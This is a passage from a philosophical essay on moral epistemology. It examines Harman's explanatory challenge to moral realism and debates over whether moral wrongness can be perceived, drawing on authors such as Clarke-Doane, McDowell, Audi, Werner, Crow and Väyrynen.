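Pust argues that nobody can be justified in accepting the strict requirement. If Harman defended it as intuitively obvious, or as fitting our intuitions about which beliefs are justified, he would be treating the content of those intuitions as evidence, when he allows only the fact that people have them. The requirement also doesn't seem to be part of the best explanation of anyone's judgments, since it is a claim about what we are justified in believing, not about psychology. So anyone who accepts it has to conclude that she isn't justified in accepting it.

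Pust considers the reply that the requirement only turns intuitions against themselves. On this reply, people who trust intuitions should stop doing so, because they find the requirement intuitive and it implies that intuitions are worthless as evidence. Pust answers that the requirement is not intuitive once people see how much they would have to give up. He makes a similar complaint against Sturgeon, who accepts the requirement but relies on supervenience to argue that moral facts meet it. Supervenience, too, is hard to fit into a causal explanation of anyone's judgments.

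Harman's best defense is probably the exception he makes for facts that reduce to explanatory ones, like those about the average American. If a justified belief is one that a reliable process produced, facts about justification qualify, and perhaps the explanatory requirement does too. Koons objects that facts about justification would still cause nothing, because they would consist of causal relations. When a cue ball knocks the eight ball into a pocket, the cue ball causes the movement, not the relation between the two balls. This objection seems to miss the exception, since a fact can reduce to causal facts without being a cause. But Koons also argues that every obstacle in principle to reducing moral facts is equally an obstacle to reducing facts about justification. The open question argument, for instance, threatens both reductions, since we can sensibly ask whether beliefs from a reliable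 process are always justified.

Koons concedes, for the sake of argument, that moral facts never cause anything, but he points out that not every explanation is causal. A football player's crossing the 35-yard line may explain why his team has a first down, but it doesn't cause the first down the way a tackle causes a bruise. "That was cruel because it caused her pain" is the same kind of explanation. Koons also thinks that we keep calling beliefs justified or unjustified because science would be impossible if we stopped, and that similar practical reasons can support moral talk.

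Practical reasons do not seem able to show which moral judgments are true. A society might run smoothly for centuries on the belief that people of low caste ought to serve people of high caste. Expressivists can also agree that we need moral talk, so Koons's defense gives little support to realism in particular.

According to Schechter, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that we can't follow Harman's advice to believe the best explanation unless some explanations are better than others, and that this is an evaluative fact. So anyone who rejects evaluative facts because they aren't needed for explanation is relying on one.

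Harman could reply that "better" here only means simpler, more general and so on, in which case a physicist can compare explanations without believing in anything evaluative. A realist can then ask why we should believe simpler explanations, which looks like a question about what we ought to think. But even if some facts about what we ought to believe are indispensable, it doesn't yet follow that burning a cat is wrong. Schechter notes that arguments like this are meant to establish normative facts in general, and that realists must then use them to support belief in specifically moral ones.

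Realists who reject Harman's requirement also lose an easy reason not to believe in witches, and they need some other way to exclude them. *The Explanatory Challenge* compares moral realism with theism in this respect. It discusses Shafer-Landau's argument that realists can answer Harman in a way that theists cannot, and rejects it as implausible in its present form.

### Mathematics and deliberation

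Harman exempts mathematics from his doubts because physicists need it to explain what they observe. A realist may think mathematical knowledge doesn't depend on this use. People knew that seven is prime long before anybody did physics, and mathematicians accept many theorems that nobody has applied. As Schechter notes, it would be odd to ask someone for her evidence that 2 is a number. He suggests that simple logical and mathematical truths, and perhaps some moral ones, are already part of our evidence, so we need not show that they explain anything.

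McGrath considers whether the claim that slavery is unjust could be the moral counterpart of 1 + 1 = 2. But she objects that the claim once seemed obviously false to countless people who fully understood it, whereas hardly anyone who understood 1 + 1 = 2 has ever thought it false. Phillips thinks W. D. Ross's work offers better candidates, such as the claim that an action's causing pain is a reason not to do it. It is much harder to find people who have denied this. But a slaveholder could accept it and believe that other reasons outweighed the pain, so a realist who starts from such claims needs much more argument before she can condemn him.

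Enoch argues that facts can earn our belief by being indispensable to something other than explanation. Schechter sets out the argument, which concerns normative facts in general:

1. We are justified in believing whatever is indispensable to explaining the world *or* to deciding what to do.
2. Deliberating about a hard choice makes sense only if we assume that there is an answer to the question of what we should do, and that this answer doesn't depend on our deliberating.
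3. So we are justified in believing that there are such answers.

The doctor who can save either one accident victim or five is trying to find out what she should do. She doesn't think that choosing to save the five will *make* it right to save them.

Schechter has three worries about this. First, the doctor may only need to avoid assuming that there is *no* answer, just as someone can look for her keys in the kitchen without believing that they are there. Second, deciding what to do is a practical project, so we may have only practical reason to accept what is indispensable to it. Third, a belief can be indispensable to deliberation without being any more likely to be true. A runner might be unable to train unless she believes that she will win, but her need for the belief is no evidence that she will. Enoch can answer that the runner could give up running, whereas none of us can stop making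 decisions. But that doesn't explain why the assumption would be true, only why we can't give it up.

### Harman, Darwin and coincidence

Philosophers often discuss Harman's argument together with two others that also start from the causes of moral belief. Sharon Street's evolutionary debunking argument starts from the claim that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what we value. Selection favored beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be an astonishing coincidence for our moral beliefs to match them.

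Street must show more than that our moral beliefs have causes unconnected with morality. Schechter once read about the red-spotted newt because he was bored. His boredom had nothing to do with newts, but that doesn't undermine his beliefs about them. He thinks the real difficulty is the coincidence of such causes giving us true moral beliefs, and he restates it without evolution as the reliability challenge. Realists think our considered moral beliefs are mostly true, so they need to explain how we came to be so reliable. If moral facts do not cause our beliefs and our beliefs do not make the moral facts what they are, there may be no explanation to give. On this view, Street's appeal to evolution only makes vivid a problem that realists already had.

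Harman asks for a reason to believe in moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-realism vs. Realism*, his argument puts a burden of proof on everyone who believes in such facts, including relativists. The reliability challenge, by contrast, is hardest for realists who think that moral facts are independent of us. On Schechter's view, they may use their moral beliefs in answering it, because they have to explain why those beliefs are reliable, not give new evidence for them.

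One such answer concerns the belief that it is good to feed your children. Survival is good, and feeding children keeps them alive, so feeding them is good. Evolution would favor the belief because parents who hold it keep their children alive. So we could not easily have been wrong about this, even if the goodness of feeding children never influenced anyone. Philosophers call a belief *safe* when the believer could not easily have been wrong about the matter. Justin Clarke-Doane holds that we have no reason to give up our moral beliefs unless we get reason to doubt that they are safe, or that we would have believed something else if the moral facts had been different.

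Korman and Locke reply with a variation on Harman's physicist. Jack believes that protons cause certain trails in a cloud chamber because Martians told him so. The Martians know no physics and said "proton" only because their psychology makes them like the sound of the word. Jack's belief is safe, since the laws of nature ensure that protons cause the trails, and the laws of Martian psychology ensure that he would hear the same story. But once he learns all this, he should obviously give up the belief. A witness who would have thought "That's wrong" whether or not the act was wrong has the same problem.

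Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, treats the coincidence as a reason to doubt a theory, whether or not it undermines particular beliefs. If a friend reports that a coin landed heads fifty times in a row, we should doubt either that the coin was fair or that she is telling the truth. Similarly, if non-naturalism makes the match between moral belief and moral truth a coincidence, we should doubt either non-naturalism or the match. Bhogal grants that such reasons aren't conclusive. The comparison is imperfect, because we know from other coins how often to expect fifty heads, but we can't find out how often creatures like us get morality right.

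### Williamson and Clarke-Doane

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) treats moral knowledge as an ordinary kind of knowledge. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) reports the book's central claim that our statements about what is good or what people ought to do often express mind-independent truths, many of which we know. Williamson also thinks that realism about value requires little, because on his view any predicate we use to evaluate things corresponds to some property. Street imagined two communities that use the word "good" for different properties, with no neutral standard for judging which use is better. Williamson answers that both communities could be expressing mind-independent truths, each about its own property.

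Clarke-Doane accepts all of this but thinks such knowledge would not settle what to do. Suppose that the doctor ought not to cut up the man in Room 306, and that she knows this. Suppose also that another community uses a slightly different word, "ought*", and that it is just as true that she ought* to cut him up and save the five. She can know both facts and still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought* to do. It doesn't help to tell her that she ought to do what she ought, because she also ought* to do what she ought*.

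A realist might say that "ought" marks a more natural division among acts than "ought*" does. Clarke-Doane replies with a comparison from Matti Eklund. If one community's word "tasty" picked out a chemically more fundamental property than another's, its members would not have better taste in food. A realist might also say that knowing what you ought to do *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if this is a fact about knowledge and settling, we can define "settling*" and raise the same problem again, and that if it instead expresses a commitment, then the commitment settles what to do, not the knowledge.

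Clarke-Doane intends the argument to apply to every kind of "ought", including the one that governs belief. A chemist who knows that she ought to accept a result could wonder in the same way whether to accept what she ought or what she ought* to accept. So the argument doesn't show that moral knowledge is worse than scientific knowledge, and Clarke-Doane presents it as a limitation of every view on which claims about what we ought to do state facts. It does count against Enoch, who thinks that we need normative facts to decide what to do. If Clarke-Doane is right, someone who knew all the normative facts would still have to decide what to do. He also suspects that we may not need these facts to decide. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but you may not also need to know that it would be good to help.

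## Can wrongness act on the senses?

Even if we may believe in moral facts that explain nothing, it doesn't follow that we can perceive them. Perception seems to need causes. We see a cup because it reflects light into our eyes, and wrongness reflects nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives the causal objection roughly as follows:

1. To perceive a property, a person must stand in the right causal relation to it.
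2. Nobody ever stands in that relation to a moral property.
3. So nobody perceives moral properties.

Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, discusses a case that shows why the first premise is attractive. A desert traveler with his eyes closed hallucinates an oasis, and by coincidence a real oasis just like it lies in front of him. His experience is accurate, but he doesn't see the oasis, because he would have had the same hallucination in front of empty sand. He seems to lack an experience caused by the oasis.

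Harman required only that moral facts help explain our observations, not that they act on our senses. He thought that even mathematical facts help explain observations, although nobody sees numbers. So a realist could answer Harman and still have to give up the claim that we perceive moral facts.

Justin McBrayer replied in 2010 that the causal objection fails whether moral properties are natural properties, qualities like color, or non-natural properties.

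### If wrongness is a natural property

McBrayer thinks that if wrongness just is some natural property, such as causing needless suffering, then people often stand in the right causal relation to it. The onlooker does, because she can hear the cat suffering.

How much this helps depends on which natural property wrongness is. On the utilitarian principle in Sturgeon's example, an act is wrong if some other act open to the agent would have yielded more pleasure, net of pain. The youths could have played football instead, but a match that never took place can't affect the onlooker's senses. She can hear the pain, but she would have to work out how it compares with what football would have yielded. So even if wrongness is a natural property, it may be one that nobody can perceive.

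Naturalists who think wrongness is irreducible need it to have effects of its own, but Sturgeon's test and program explanations give only disputed support for the claim that it does.

### If wrongness is like a color

Philosophers often call color a secondary quality, meaning that we can't say what it is without mentioning how things look to perceivers. Shape is a primary quality, since a thing can be square whatever squareness looks like to anyone. McBrayer's example is a chair that looks brown at midday. On this view of color, our eyes are affected by other properties of the chair, such as how its surface reflects light, rather than by its brownness, yet we can still see that it is brown. If moral properties are secondary qualities too, then the onlooker can perceive that the act is wrong because the properties that make it wrong affect her in the right way.

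John McDowell's "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), a reply to Mackie, had already made the comparison with color famous. Mackie had argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the world and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. McDowell thought Mackie had assumed that a real property must be like shape. Colors depend on perceivers in one way, since to be red is roughly to be such as to look red to normal people in normal light. But a tomato doesn't stop being red when everyone leaves the room, and a person can be wrong about its color. McDowell thought values could be real in the same way, and he compared values and our responses to siblings, neither being the parent of the other.

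McDowell himself pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because a red thing only has to *cause* a certain experience, whereas a cruel act *merits* condemnation. If a virus permanently altered everyone's eyes so that tomatoes looked gray, we might reasonably say that tomatoes had become gray. But if a virus made everyone enjoy watching cats burn, burning them would still merit horror, even though nobody felt any.

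This matters for the causal objection because McBrayer's account of the brown chair explains only what causes a response. Properties of the act make the onlooker condemn it, just as properties of the chair make it look brown. But the act would also affect the man who enjoys cruelty, and we need to know why it merits the onlooker's response rather than his. We can settle who counts as a normal observer of color by finding out how most people's eyes work. A normal observer of wrongness, however, would have to be someone who responds as she should, and we can't identify such a person without making moral judgments.

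Patkowski, in a thesis on McDowell, accordingly separates the theory's claim that values depend on our responses from its claim that those responses must be fitting. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, sees a dilemma in McDowell's reply. On one interpretation it vindicates realism about values but doesn't answer Mackie, and on the other it answers Mackie but threatens realism. The virus example suggests why. If wrongness is only a power to cause disapproval, it isn't strange, but it changes when people change. If it is what merits disapproval, it doesn't change when they do, but Mackie can ask what meriting is and how anybody detects it.

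### Audi on seeing one thing by seeing another

Robert Audi thinks that moral perception is causal in the ordinary way, but that its causes are the base properties. In *Moral Perception Defended* (2015), he compares perceiving with acting. You greet a friend by raising your hand. The greeting isn't a separate movement, and you couldn't greet her that way without moving. Similarly, you see a tree by seeing its colored foliage and its shape. You don't see the colors and shapes by seeing anything else, so Audi calls this perception basic. He thinks that we see a wrong by seeing properties that make it wrong, as when we see a man do wrong by seeing him slash the tires of someone else's car.

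Audi doesn't expect wrongness to look like anything in the way that a tree does. When relief workers give one family a larger box of food than they give equally needy but larger families in the same line, we can see the boxes and where they are, but we can't locate the injustice in the same way. He calls colors and shapes *perceptual* properties and injustice *perceptible*, meaning that we can be aware of it through the senses by way of perceptual properties. On his account, the observer adds a felt sense that the deed does not fit its circumstances, and this sense is integrated with what she sees. Whether that feeling is part of visual experience is a further question.

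Seeing a wrong act is not enough for moral perception. A dog that watched the youths burn the cat would see the flames and hear the screams, and what it saw would be wrong, but it would not see *that* the act was wrong. Similarly, a person can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty.

The fire and the screams affect the dog's senses as well as the woman's, and perhaps the dog's hearing is better, but the dog isn't aware that the act is wrong. So causal contact with the properties that make the act wrong can't explain the woman's awareness that it is wrong. Audi accepts this. He says that to see the wrong in the tire slashing, you must already know that the car belongs to someone else and have some understanding of why destroying another person's property matters.

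Harman would say that this concedes his point, since the difference between the woman and the dog lies in her moral sensibility. But differences between observers don't show that there is nothing to see. The visitor and the radiologist also receive the same light from the X-ray, and only the radiologist sees that there is a tumor. However, the man who despises interracial marriage also feels that the couple's kiss is unfitting. Audi can say that the man perceives no wrong because there is none, but the causal story is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which feeling responds to something real.

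### If wrongness is not natural

Non-naturalists usually accept that wrongness causes nothing. McBrayer responds to them by asking why perception should require a causal relation. He thinks the traveler's experience of the oasis doesn't count as perception because it is accurate only by accident, so any connection that rules out such accidents should be enough. Supervenience is such a connection, because if the cat's agony and the youths' enjoyment of it are present, the act is necessarily wrong.

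Killoren calls the resulting picture the Fork Model, because one set of natural facts explains two things:

- the cat's agony → (causes) → the act seems wrong to the onlooker
- the cat's agony → (makes it the case that) → the act is wrong

The wrongness does not cause how the act seems, but the match between them is no coincidence.

Killoren accepts this model but thinks that McBrayer defends it for the wrong reason. He reads McBrayer as replacing the causal requirement with a requirement that a reliable process produce the experience, and he argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. If you drive through a region where most of the barns are painted fronts and glance at one of the few real ones, you see a real barn, even though the process is unreliable there and perhaps you don't *know* that the barn is real. Now suppose that Andy has a brain tumor that makes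 it seem to him that everyone he looks at has an invisible, intangible spirit animal, and that, by chance, everyone does have one. Andy is always right, but he doesn't perceive spirit animals.

Killoren therefore proposes that the perceiver must stand in an appropriate *explanatory* relation to the fact. The onlooker does so through the fork, but Andy does not, because the spirit animals and the tumor are unrelated.

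This proposal needs a strict reading of "appropriate". Suppose that the low pressure that will bring tomorrow's storm also makes an old sailor's knee ache, and that the ache makes it seem to him, without any inference, that a storm is coming. He still doesn't perceive tomorrow's storm. A non-naturalist can reply that the storm is a separate, later event, whereas the wrongness belongs to the act the onlooker is watching. That difference is real, but relying on it means accepting that a common cause alone isn't enough for perception.

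The fork also depends on supervenience. Non-naturalists find it hard to explain why wrongness and agony must go together if they are entirely different kinds of thing. Faraci (2017), in *Hybrid Non-Naturalism Does Not Meet the Supervenience Challenge*, describes this as a distinctive problem for non-naturalists. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, argues that if non-naturalism is true, we should doubt that the moral supervenes on the natural at all. In that case the cat's agony would not guarantee that the act was wrong, and the match between the act and the onlooker's experience could again be an accident.

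### Trees, anger and cups

The demand for a direct causal relation may rule out far more than moral perception. Light from a tree's needles and bark is enough to produce a ranger's experience of the tree. If the property of being a pine also had to cause that experience, the experience would have more causes than it needs. So the causal objection may imply that nobody ever sees that a tree is a pine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an old puzzle about how thoughts can cause anything if events in the brain are enough to move the body, and suggests that defenders of moral perception can use the solutions to that puzzle.

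Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, uses a similar argument to reconcile three claims that look inconsistent: that non-natural properties cause nothing, that perception is essentially causal, and that we perceive non-natural properties. He assumes that we can perceive more than colors, shapes and sounds, as many philosophers now believe. They have argued that we perceive:

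- absences, such as the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, or silence;
- what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, which are possibilities for action, such as a cup's being easy to pick up;
- other people's mental states, such as the anger in someone's face.

It isn't clear that absences or affordances cause anything, and people say they saw that someone was angry without first settling whether mental states do. Werner concludes that perception must meet only a weaker requirement. If an experience presents something as having a property, then either that property or some lower-level property by which we perceive it must help to cause the experience. If Norma sees someone set a cat on fire and her experience presents this as bad, the experience meets the requirement because the fire and the cat affect her eyes.

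Trees and anger help the realist less than they seem to. A pine has needles because it is a pine, and a man scowls because he is angry. In both cases the property we are supposed to perceive helps to produce the appearance by which we perceive it, as the proton produces the vapor trail. But the act of burning the cat is wrong because the fire hurts the cat, so the wrongness does not help to produce the pain. Someone could therefore insist that perception requires a causal relation, at least an indirect one, and still accept that we see trees and anger but not wrongness.

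Cups are a better comparison. A cup is easy to pick up because of its size and shape, not the other way around. If we really perceive that it is easy to pick up, then we can perceive a property that depends on the ones that affect our eyes. Werner admits that philosophers disagree about whether we perceive affordances like this one, but says he knows of nobody who denies it on the ground that they cause nothing. I think this shows that the first premise of the causal objection is too strong as it stands, or at least needs a defense that doesn't mention morality.

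A toddler who misjudges a cup drops it. People and other animals constantly get this kind of correction about what they can lift, climb and eat, so it isn't surprising that they become good at seeing these things. But an onlooker judging whether an act is wrong gets correction only from other people's moral opinions.

### Crow's mystery

Crow (2014) raises a similar problem in *The Mystery of Moral Perception*. He puts the reliability challenge to non-naturalists who believe in moral perception, and argues that contact with the base properties doesn't meet it. He doesn't insist that wrongness must cause our experiences.

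When you take hold of a tomato, its round surface presses on the nerves in your hand, and you experience it as round. Crow compares this to a photocopier, which reproduces what someone puts into it. If the onlooker perceives wrongness, the process must be more complicated, because the input is agony and the output is an experience of wrongness. Her mind must be following a rule, which Crow calls a bridge principle, that connects some non-moral features with wrongness. If someone's mind followed the rule that torturing babies is right, it would look right to him whenever he saw it happen. He would be wrong every time, even though the babies' screams would affect his ears exactly as they affect ours. Causal contact with the screams explains why our beliefs about the screams are reliable, but it doesn't explain why we follow a true rule instead of his.

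Crow also argues that if the onlooker *believes* the principle that tormenting animals for fun is wrong, and infers from it, perhaps unconsciously, that the youths are acting wrongly, then her belief in the principle must itself be justified. She can't have learned the principle by moral perception, or by generalizing from wrong acts she had seen, because on this account moral perception already depends on believing it. Nor can she infer it as the best explanation of non-moral facts, because non-naturalists think that moral facts don't explain any. Crow concludes that her justification must be a priori, meaning that it comes from thought and not from sense experience, like our justification for believing that nothing is red and green all over. But non-naturalists had turned to perception to avoid mysterious a priori knowledge.

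His argument about justification is much less convincing for accounts that involve no inference. According to Fodor, the visual system assumes that certain fins are the edges of corners, and people don't have to justify this assumption before trusting their eyes. If the onlooker's mind follows a moral rule in the same way, she may not need to justify that rule either. Crow recognizes that such accounts need no prior belief. But he argues that the experience of wrongness they describe is so faint, and so dependent on the rest of what we see, that it is hard to distinguish from an a priori intuition. This is a reason to doubt the accounts, but it does not refute them.

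The question about reliability remains, because it applies to rules we follow as well as to rules we believe. Crow considers the reply that ordinary perception has the same problem. When you look at a tomato, you may experience it as having a back, although no light reaches you from the back. He doesn't try to prove that the two cases differ, but they might, since anyone can turn a tomato around and look. He also considers the reply that evolution gave us true moral rules. He answers that evolution could then equally have given us reliable a priori intuitions, so perception would have no advantage.

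### What perception might add

Werner thinks that demanding an explanation of reliability is the wrong challenge, because we might be able to explain why a method never fails even though it has nothing to do with the truths in question, much as in the case of Jack and the Martians. Like Korman and Locke, he prefers to ask for an explanatory connection between the moral facts and our moral beliefs. He argues that perception can provide this connection, unlike a priori methods.

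One obstacle is that evolution plausibly gave us accurate perception of rocks and predators but not of badness. Werner answers that evolution needn't be what connects our perception to badness. He borrows the example of an insect species whose coloring hides it from predators. Natural selection explains why the species has this coloring, but a particular insect has it because it ate a certain kind of moss when young. A person's own history can be enough to explain why they perceive badness accurately, just as it can explain a chemist's knowledge of chemistry, which evolution did not select for.

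Werner's proposed connection has two links. Badness helps to explain why certain experiences represent badness, and this connects our use of those experiences with their reliability. The first link concerns content fixing, or what makes a mental state represent one thing and not another. A fuel gauge represents the level of fuel because the level moves the needle. If badness causes nothing, it can't fix the content of an experience in that way, so a non-naturalist needs some other account. Werner says that he doesn't supply one here and that the whole approach could fail without it. He has proposed an account elsewhere, but he isn't sure it is compatible with this argument.

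The advantage over a priori methods depends on the same missing account. Werner's main rivals think that we get moral knowledge by having moral concepts and reflecting on them. He says that on their view we have the concept before it comes to refer to badness, so badness doesn't explain why we have it. But his rivals also have to explain what makes it a concept *of badness*. If their explanation mentions badness itself, they can claim the same kind of connection. Werner grants that one a priori view might already qualify, the view associated with the mathematician Kurt Gödel that we are directly acquainted with abstract things, but he suspects that it has other problems.

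Werner's argument also assumes that moral experiences are reliable. He thinks this is fair because the skeptic claims that even reliable moral experiences would be unconnected with the moral facts. If he could complete the first link, the two links would answer the skeptic. They wouldn't answer Crow, who asks why our minds follow true moral rules when the man who despises the couple's marriage follows a false one.

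## Does wrongness show up in what we see?

Even if perception does not require wrongness to act on the senses, it seems to require that an experience can present an act as wrong. Many philosophers doubt that any experience does, because wrongness seems to have no look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this "looks objection" to Michael Huemer, among others, and states it roughly as follows:

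1. Perception can justify a moral belief only if the moral property looks some way.
2. Moral properties do not look any way.
3. So perception cannot justify any moral belief.

Justin McBrayer answers that a property can be visible without having one look. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun both look dangerous, though they look nothing alike. If we can tell by sight that each is dangerous, then wrongness doesn't need a single look to be visible either. We can also see cars, though a car looks different from the front and from the side.

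This reply works if "looks" means the visible features that a thing usually has. But the objector may mean what it is *like* to see something, such as yellow. The question is then what an experience of wrongness adds to seeing the fire and hearing the cat. The encyclopedia points out that McBrayer doesn't consider this reading. His example doesn't help with it, because we can ask the same question about danger. Perhaps we see a snake and just know that snakes are dangerous.

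### Pine trees and foreign words

Robert Cowan tried to explain how someone could learn to see wrongness by comparing it with learning to see that a tree is a pine. People show you some pines and tell you what they are, and you remember their look together with the category. Later, you recognize a pine when it matches the look you remember.

Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, objects that this works only for things with a typical look. Burning a cat, cheating on a spouse and committing corporate fraud have nothing visible in common. He thinks the same is true of cruelty. A medieval torturer is cruel to his prisoner, and so is a lukewarm lover who flirts with someone else in front of you to hurt you, but the two acts needn't look at all alike.

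Perhaps we store many different looks for wrongness, as we presumably do for danger. We still couldn't see the wrongness of fraud, since committing it mostly looks like ordinary typing, but defenders of moral perception claim only that we can see *some* moral properties. A more serious difficulty is that innocent acts can look like wrong ones. A stored image of one man punching another would fit a boxing match as well as an assault.

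Reiland thinks that hearing the meaning of a word is a better comparison. "Ophthalmologist" and "eye doctor" sound nothing alike but mean the same thing, while "koristama" means "clean" in Estonian and "adorn" in Finnish. So if we hear meanings at all, it must be because knowing a language changes how we experience its sounds. Similarly, an emotion or a judgment might change an onlooker's visual experience so that the act looks wrong to her, which would be a case of cognitive penetration. Her experience could then present the act as wrong even though wrong acts have no typical look. But many philosophers think that we hear only sounds and then understand them, and someone could say the same about wrongness.

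### Thin and rich views of experience

The content of an experience is how it presents things as being, which may not be how they are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, your experience presents two equal lines as unequal. On a thin view of perceptual content, vision presents only colors, shapes, positions, motion and the like, and hearing presents only properties such as volume and pitch. On a rich view, experience can also present something as a tomato or as the sound of a trumpet. Chappell (2024), in *Phenomenal Socialism*, quotes these examples from Tim Bayne, who calls the two sides conservatives and liberals. Chappell goes further than most liberals and argues that the properties we directly perceive are *primarily* high-level ones, such as being a tomato.

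Everyone agrees that you can find out by looking that there is a tomato in the bowl. The dispute is about whether your visual experience presents the thing as a tomato (the rich view) or you only judge that it is one in response to the experience (the thin view). If the thin view is true, wrongness can't be part of what we see, since it would be very odd for vision to include wrongness but not being a tomato. If the rich view is true, wrongness might be part of what we see, but we would need a further argument to show that it is, because experience might present things as tomatoes without presenting actions as wrong.

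Susanna Siegel developed the method of phenomenal contrast to settle such questions. We find two experiences that differ in what they are like and ask what best explains the difference. In one of her cases, you see the silhouettes of two objects. One bumps into the other, which begins to roll. In the contrasting case, the second shape starts to move whenever the first moves toward it, and the distance between them never changes. Siegel argues that these experiences feel different because only the first presents one shape as *causing* the other to move. A defender of the thin view could answer that the shapes touch only in the first scene, and that the thin view already allows us to see this.

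Another of Siegel's cases avoids that reply by keeping the scene the same. *Seeing Right from Wrong* (Werner 2016) quotes her example of someone who has never seen a pine tree and is hired to cut down all the pines in a mixed grove. After some weeks, the pines stand out at a glance. Siegel explains this by saying that the worker's experience now presents them as pines. But perhaps the worker has only learned to look at the needles first, or to make the same judgment faster. The method doesn't favor either side from the start, but it depends on comparing explanations, and people can disagree about which is best.

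### Norma and Pathos

Werner uses this method to argue that experience can present things as morally bad. He assumes that there are moral facts and that people know some of them. He thinks it is hard to find a moral version of the pine tree case, because most people learn to notice moral features too gradually for there to be a clear before and after. So he compares two people instead, as we can with color vision when one person sees a number in a pattern of red and green dots and a color-blind person sees only dots.

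Norma is an ordinary adult. Pathos can work out what other people feel, but their feelings do not move him. Both of them round Harman's corner and see the youths set fire to the cat. The argument then runs:

1. What it is like for Norma to witness this differs from what it is like for Pathos.
2. The best explanation of the difference is that Norma's experience presents the burning as bad and Pathos's does not.
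3. So some moral properties can be part of the content of experience.

The evidence for the first step comes from studies of people who score high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. When researchers showed them sad faces, their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, changed much less than other people's. Other researchers startled people with a noise while they looked at pictures. Ordinary participants startled more when the picture was unpleasant, such as one of a mutilated animal, but the picture made no difference to how much high scorers startled. Werner admits that these studies measure bodily responses, not experiences, but he thinks they are the best evidence anyone could expect to have.

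To support the second step, he says Norma's experience meets three conditions that philosophers often take to be enough for a mental state to represent something. She tends to have experiences like this when something bad is happening. She wouldn't easily have one otherwise, at least in her usual surroundings. These experiences also lead her to believe that something bad is happening.

He also tries to rule out other explanations of the contrast:

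- **Norma believes that the burning is bad.** But Pathos could believe this too. Someone might have drilled him in moral rules until he could apply them instantly, and Norma's experience would presumably still be different from his.
- **Norma wants the suffering to stop.** But Pathos would want this too if someone paid him $500 for every cat he saved. And Norma might not want it if she knew that a hidden villain would shoot the youths unless the cat burned.
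- **Only Norma sees that the cat is in pain.** But tests suggest that people like Pathos are as good as others at recognizing distress.
- **Norma is only aware of her own distress.** But when a hiker is afraid of a snake, the fear seems to be about the danger from the snake, and not only about the hiker's pounding heart. Norma's distress could be about the badness of the burning in the same way.

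Norma may also have an intuition, meaning a state that is neither a belief nor a perception, in which the burning simply seems bad to her. Werner thinks this explanation needs more work before it can compete with his, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Reiland thinks that all of this overlooks the obvious explanation, that Norma feels empathy and Pathos doesn't. Empathy feels like something, and it can be directed at the cat without being a perception of the cat. So we can explain the whole contrast without supposing that their *visual* experiences differ. Werner has a partial answer, because he allows that emotions may themselves be a kind of perception. But if they aren't, the objection seems right. Werner's evidence is about emotional responses, and we would expect the same differences if Norma and Pathos saw exactly the same thing and only Norma cared.

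Reiland adds that we don't need a change in Norma's visual experience to explain her belief. She sees the youths burn the cat, feels empathy for it, has the sense that the act is wrong, and comes to believe that it is. Her empathy might also alter what she sees, but she would have reached the same belief anyway, so we have no reason to suppose that it does. This doesn't prove that empathy never alters what we see, since the mind may do things that serve no purpose in forming beliefs, but anyone who claims that it does needs other evidence.

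### Väyrynen's rival explanation

Väyrynen's *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2017) offers a fuller alternative. He accepts for the sake of argument that beliefs can influence experience and that we can see that a tree is a pine, so his doubts are specifically about moral properties.

He distinguishes an overall experience from the perceptual experience that is part of it. Suppose you are frightened in a dark forest, surrounded by strange noises. The noises and the fear belong to one overall experience, which would be different if you were just as frightened in a silent forest. It doesn't follow that the fear is part of what you hear. Similarly, seeing the cat burn and being struck by the wrongness of it can belong to one overall experience, although the wrongness is not part of what you see.

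Väyrynen contrasts Norma with Alex, who also lacks her emotional responses. Alex also judges that the burning is bad, but he has to figure it out. On Väyrynen's account, this is what happens when Norma sees the youths:

1. She perceives non-moral features of the scene, such as the fire and the cat's distress.
2. These engage moral beliefs that she already holds, such as that causing pointless suffering is normally wrong.
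3. She moves from what she perceives to the thought that the burning is bad. This transition is so habitual that she doesn't notice making it, and she may be unable to say what it depends on.
4. Her moral beliefs have also shaped her emotions over the years, so she feels revulsion at the same moment, and all of this seems to her like a single experience.

Alex reaches the same thought in a similar way, but slowly and without the revulsion. Väyrynen doesn't insist that the transition is strictly an inference. It might be more like distrusting a used-car salesman when you can't say what is wrong with him.

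Väyrynen argues that Werner's three conditions prove too little by applying them to a physicist like Harman's, whom he calls Marie. When a vapor trail strikes her as a proton's, her response meets all three. But concluding that her visual experience presents protons would be rash, because her response may just be habitual scientific judgment. Norma's may likewise be habitual moral judgment.

In his other main example, Greg, an experienced winemaker, says that he tastes various qualities in a wine and uses them to decide whether it is a fine one. Michael, a connoisseur, says that he can taste the fineness too. Both can recognize a fine wine, and Väyrynen sees no reason to think that Michael has an ability or training that Greg lacks. In real life, Greg's verdict would sometimes come at once, and Michael would sometimes have to think. So their experiences probably differ only in how quickly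 the verdict comes and how closely the pleasure blends with the taste. We can explain this without supposing that Michael tastes something that Greg does not.

Someone who believes that we can taste fineness could agree that the two men have the same ability, and say that Greg also tastes fineness but is more cautious in describing what he tastes. The example is good evidence that we can't discover the content of an experience by asking people what they taste or see. That is a problem for anyone who relies on the onlooker's report that she just saw that the act was wrong, but it doesn't show that the report is false.

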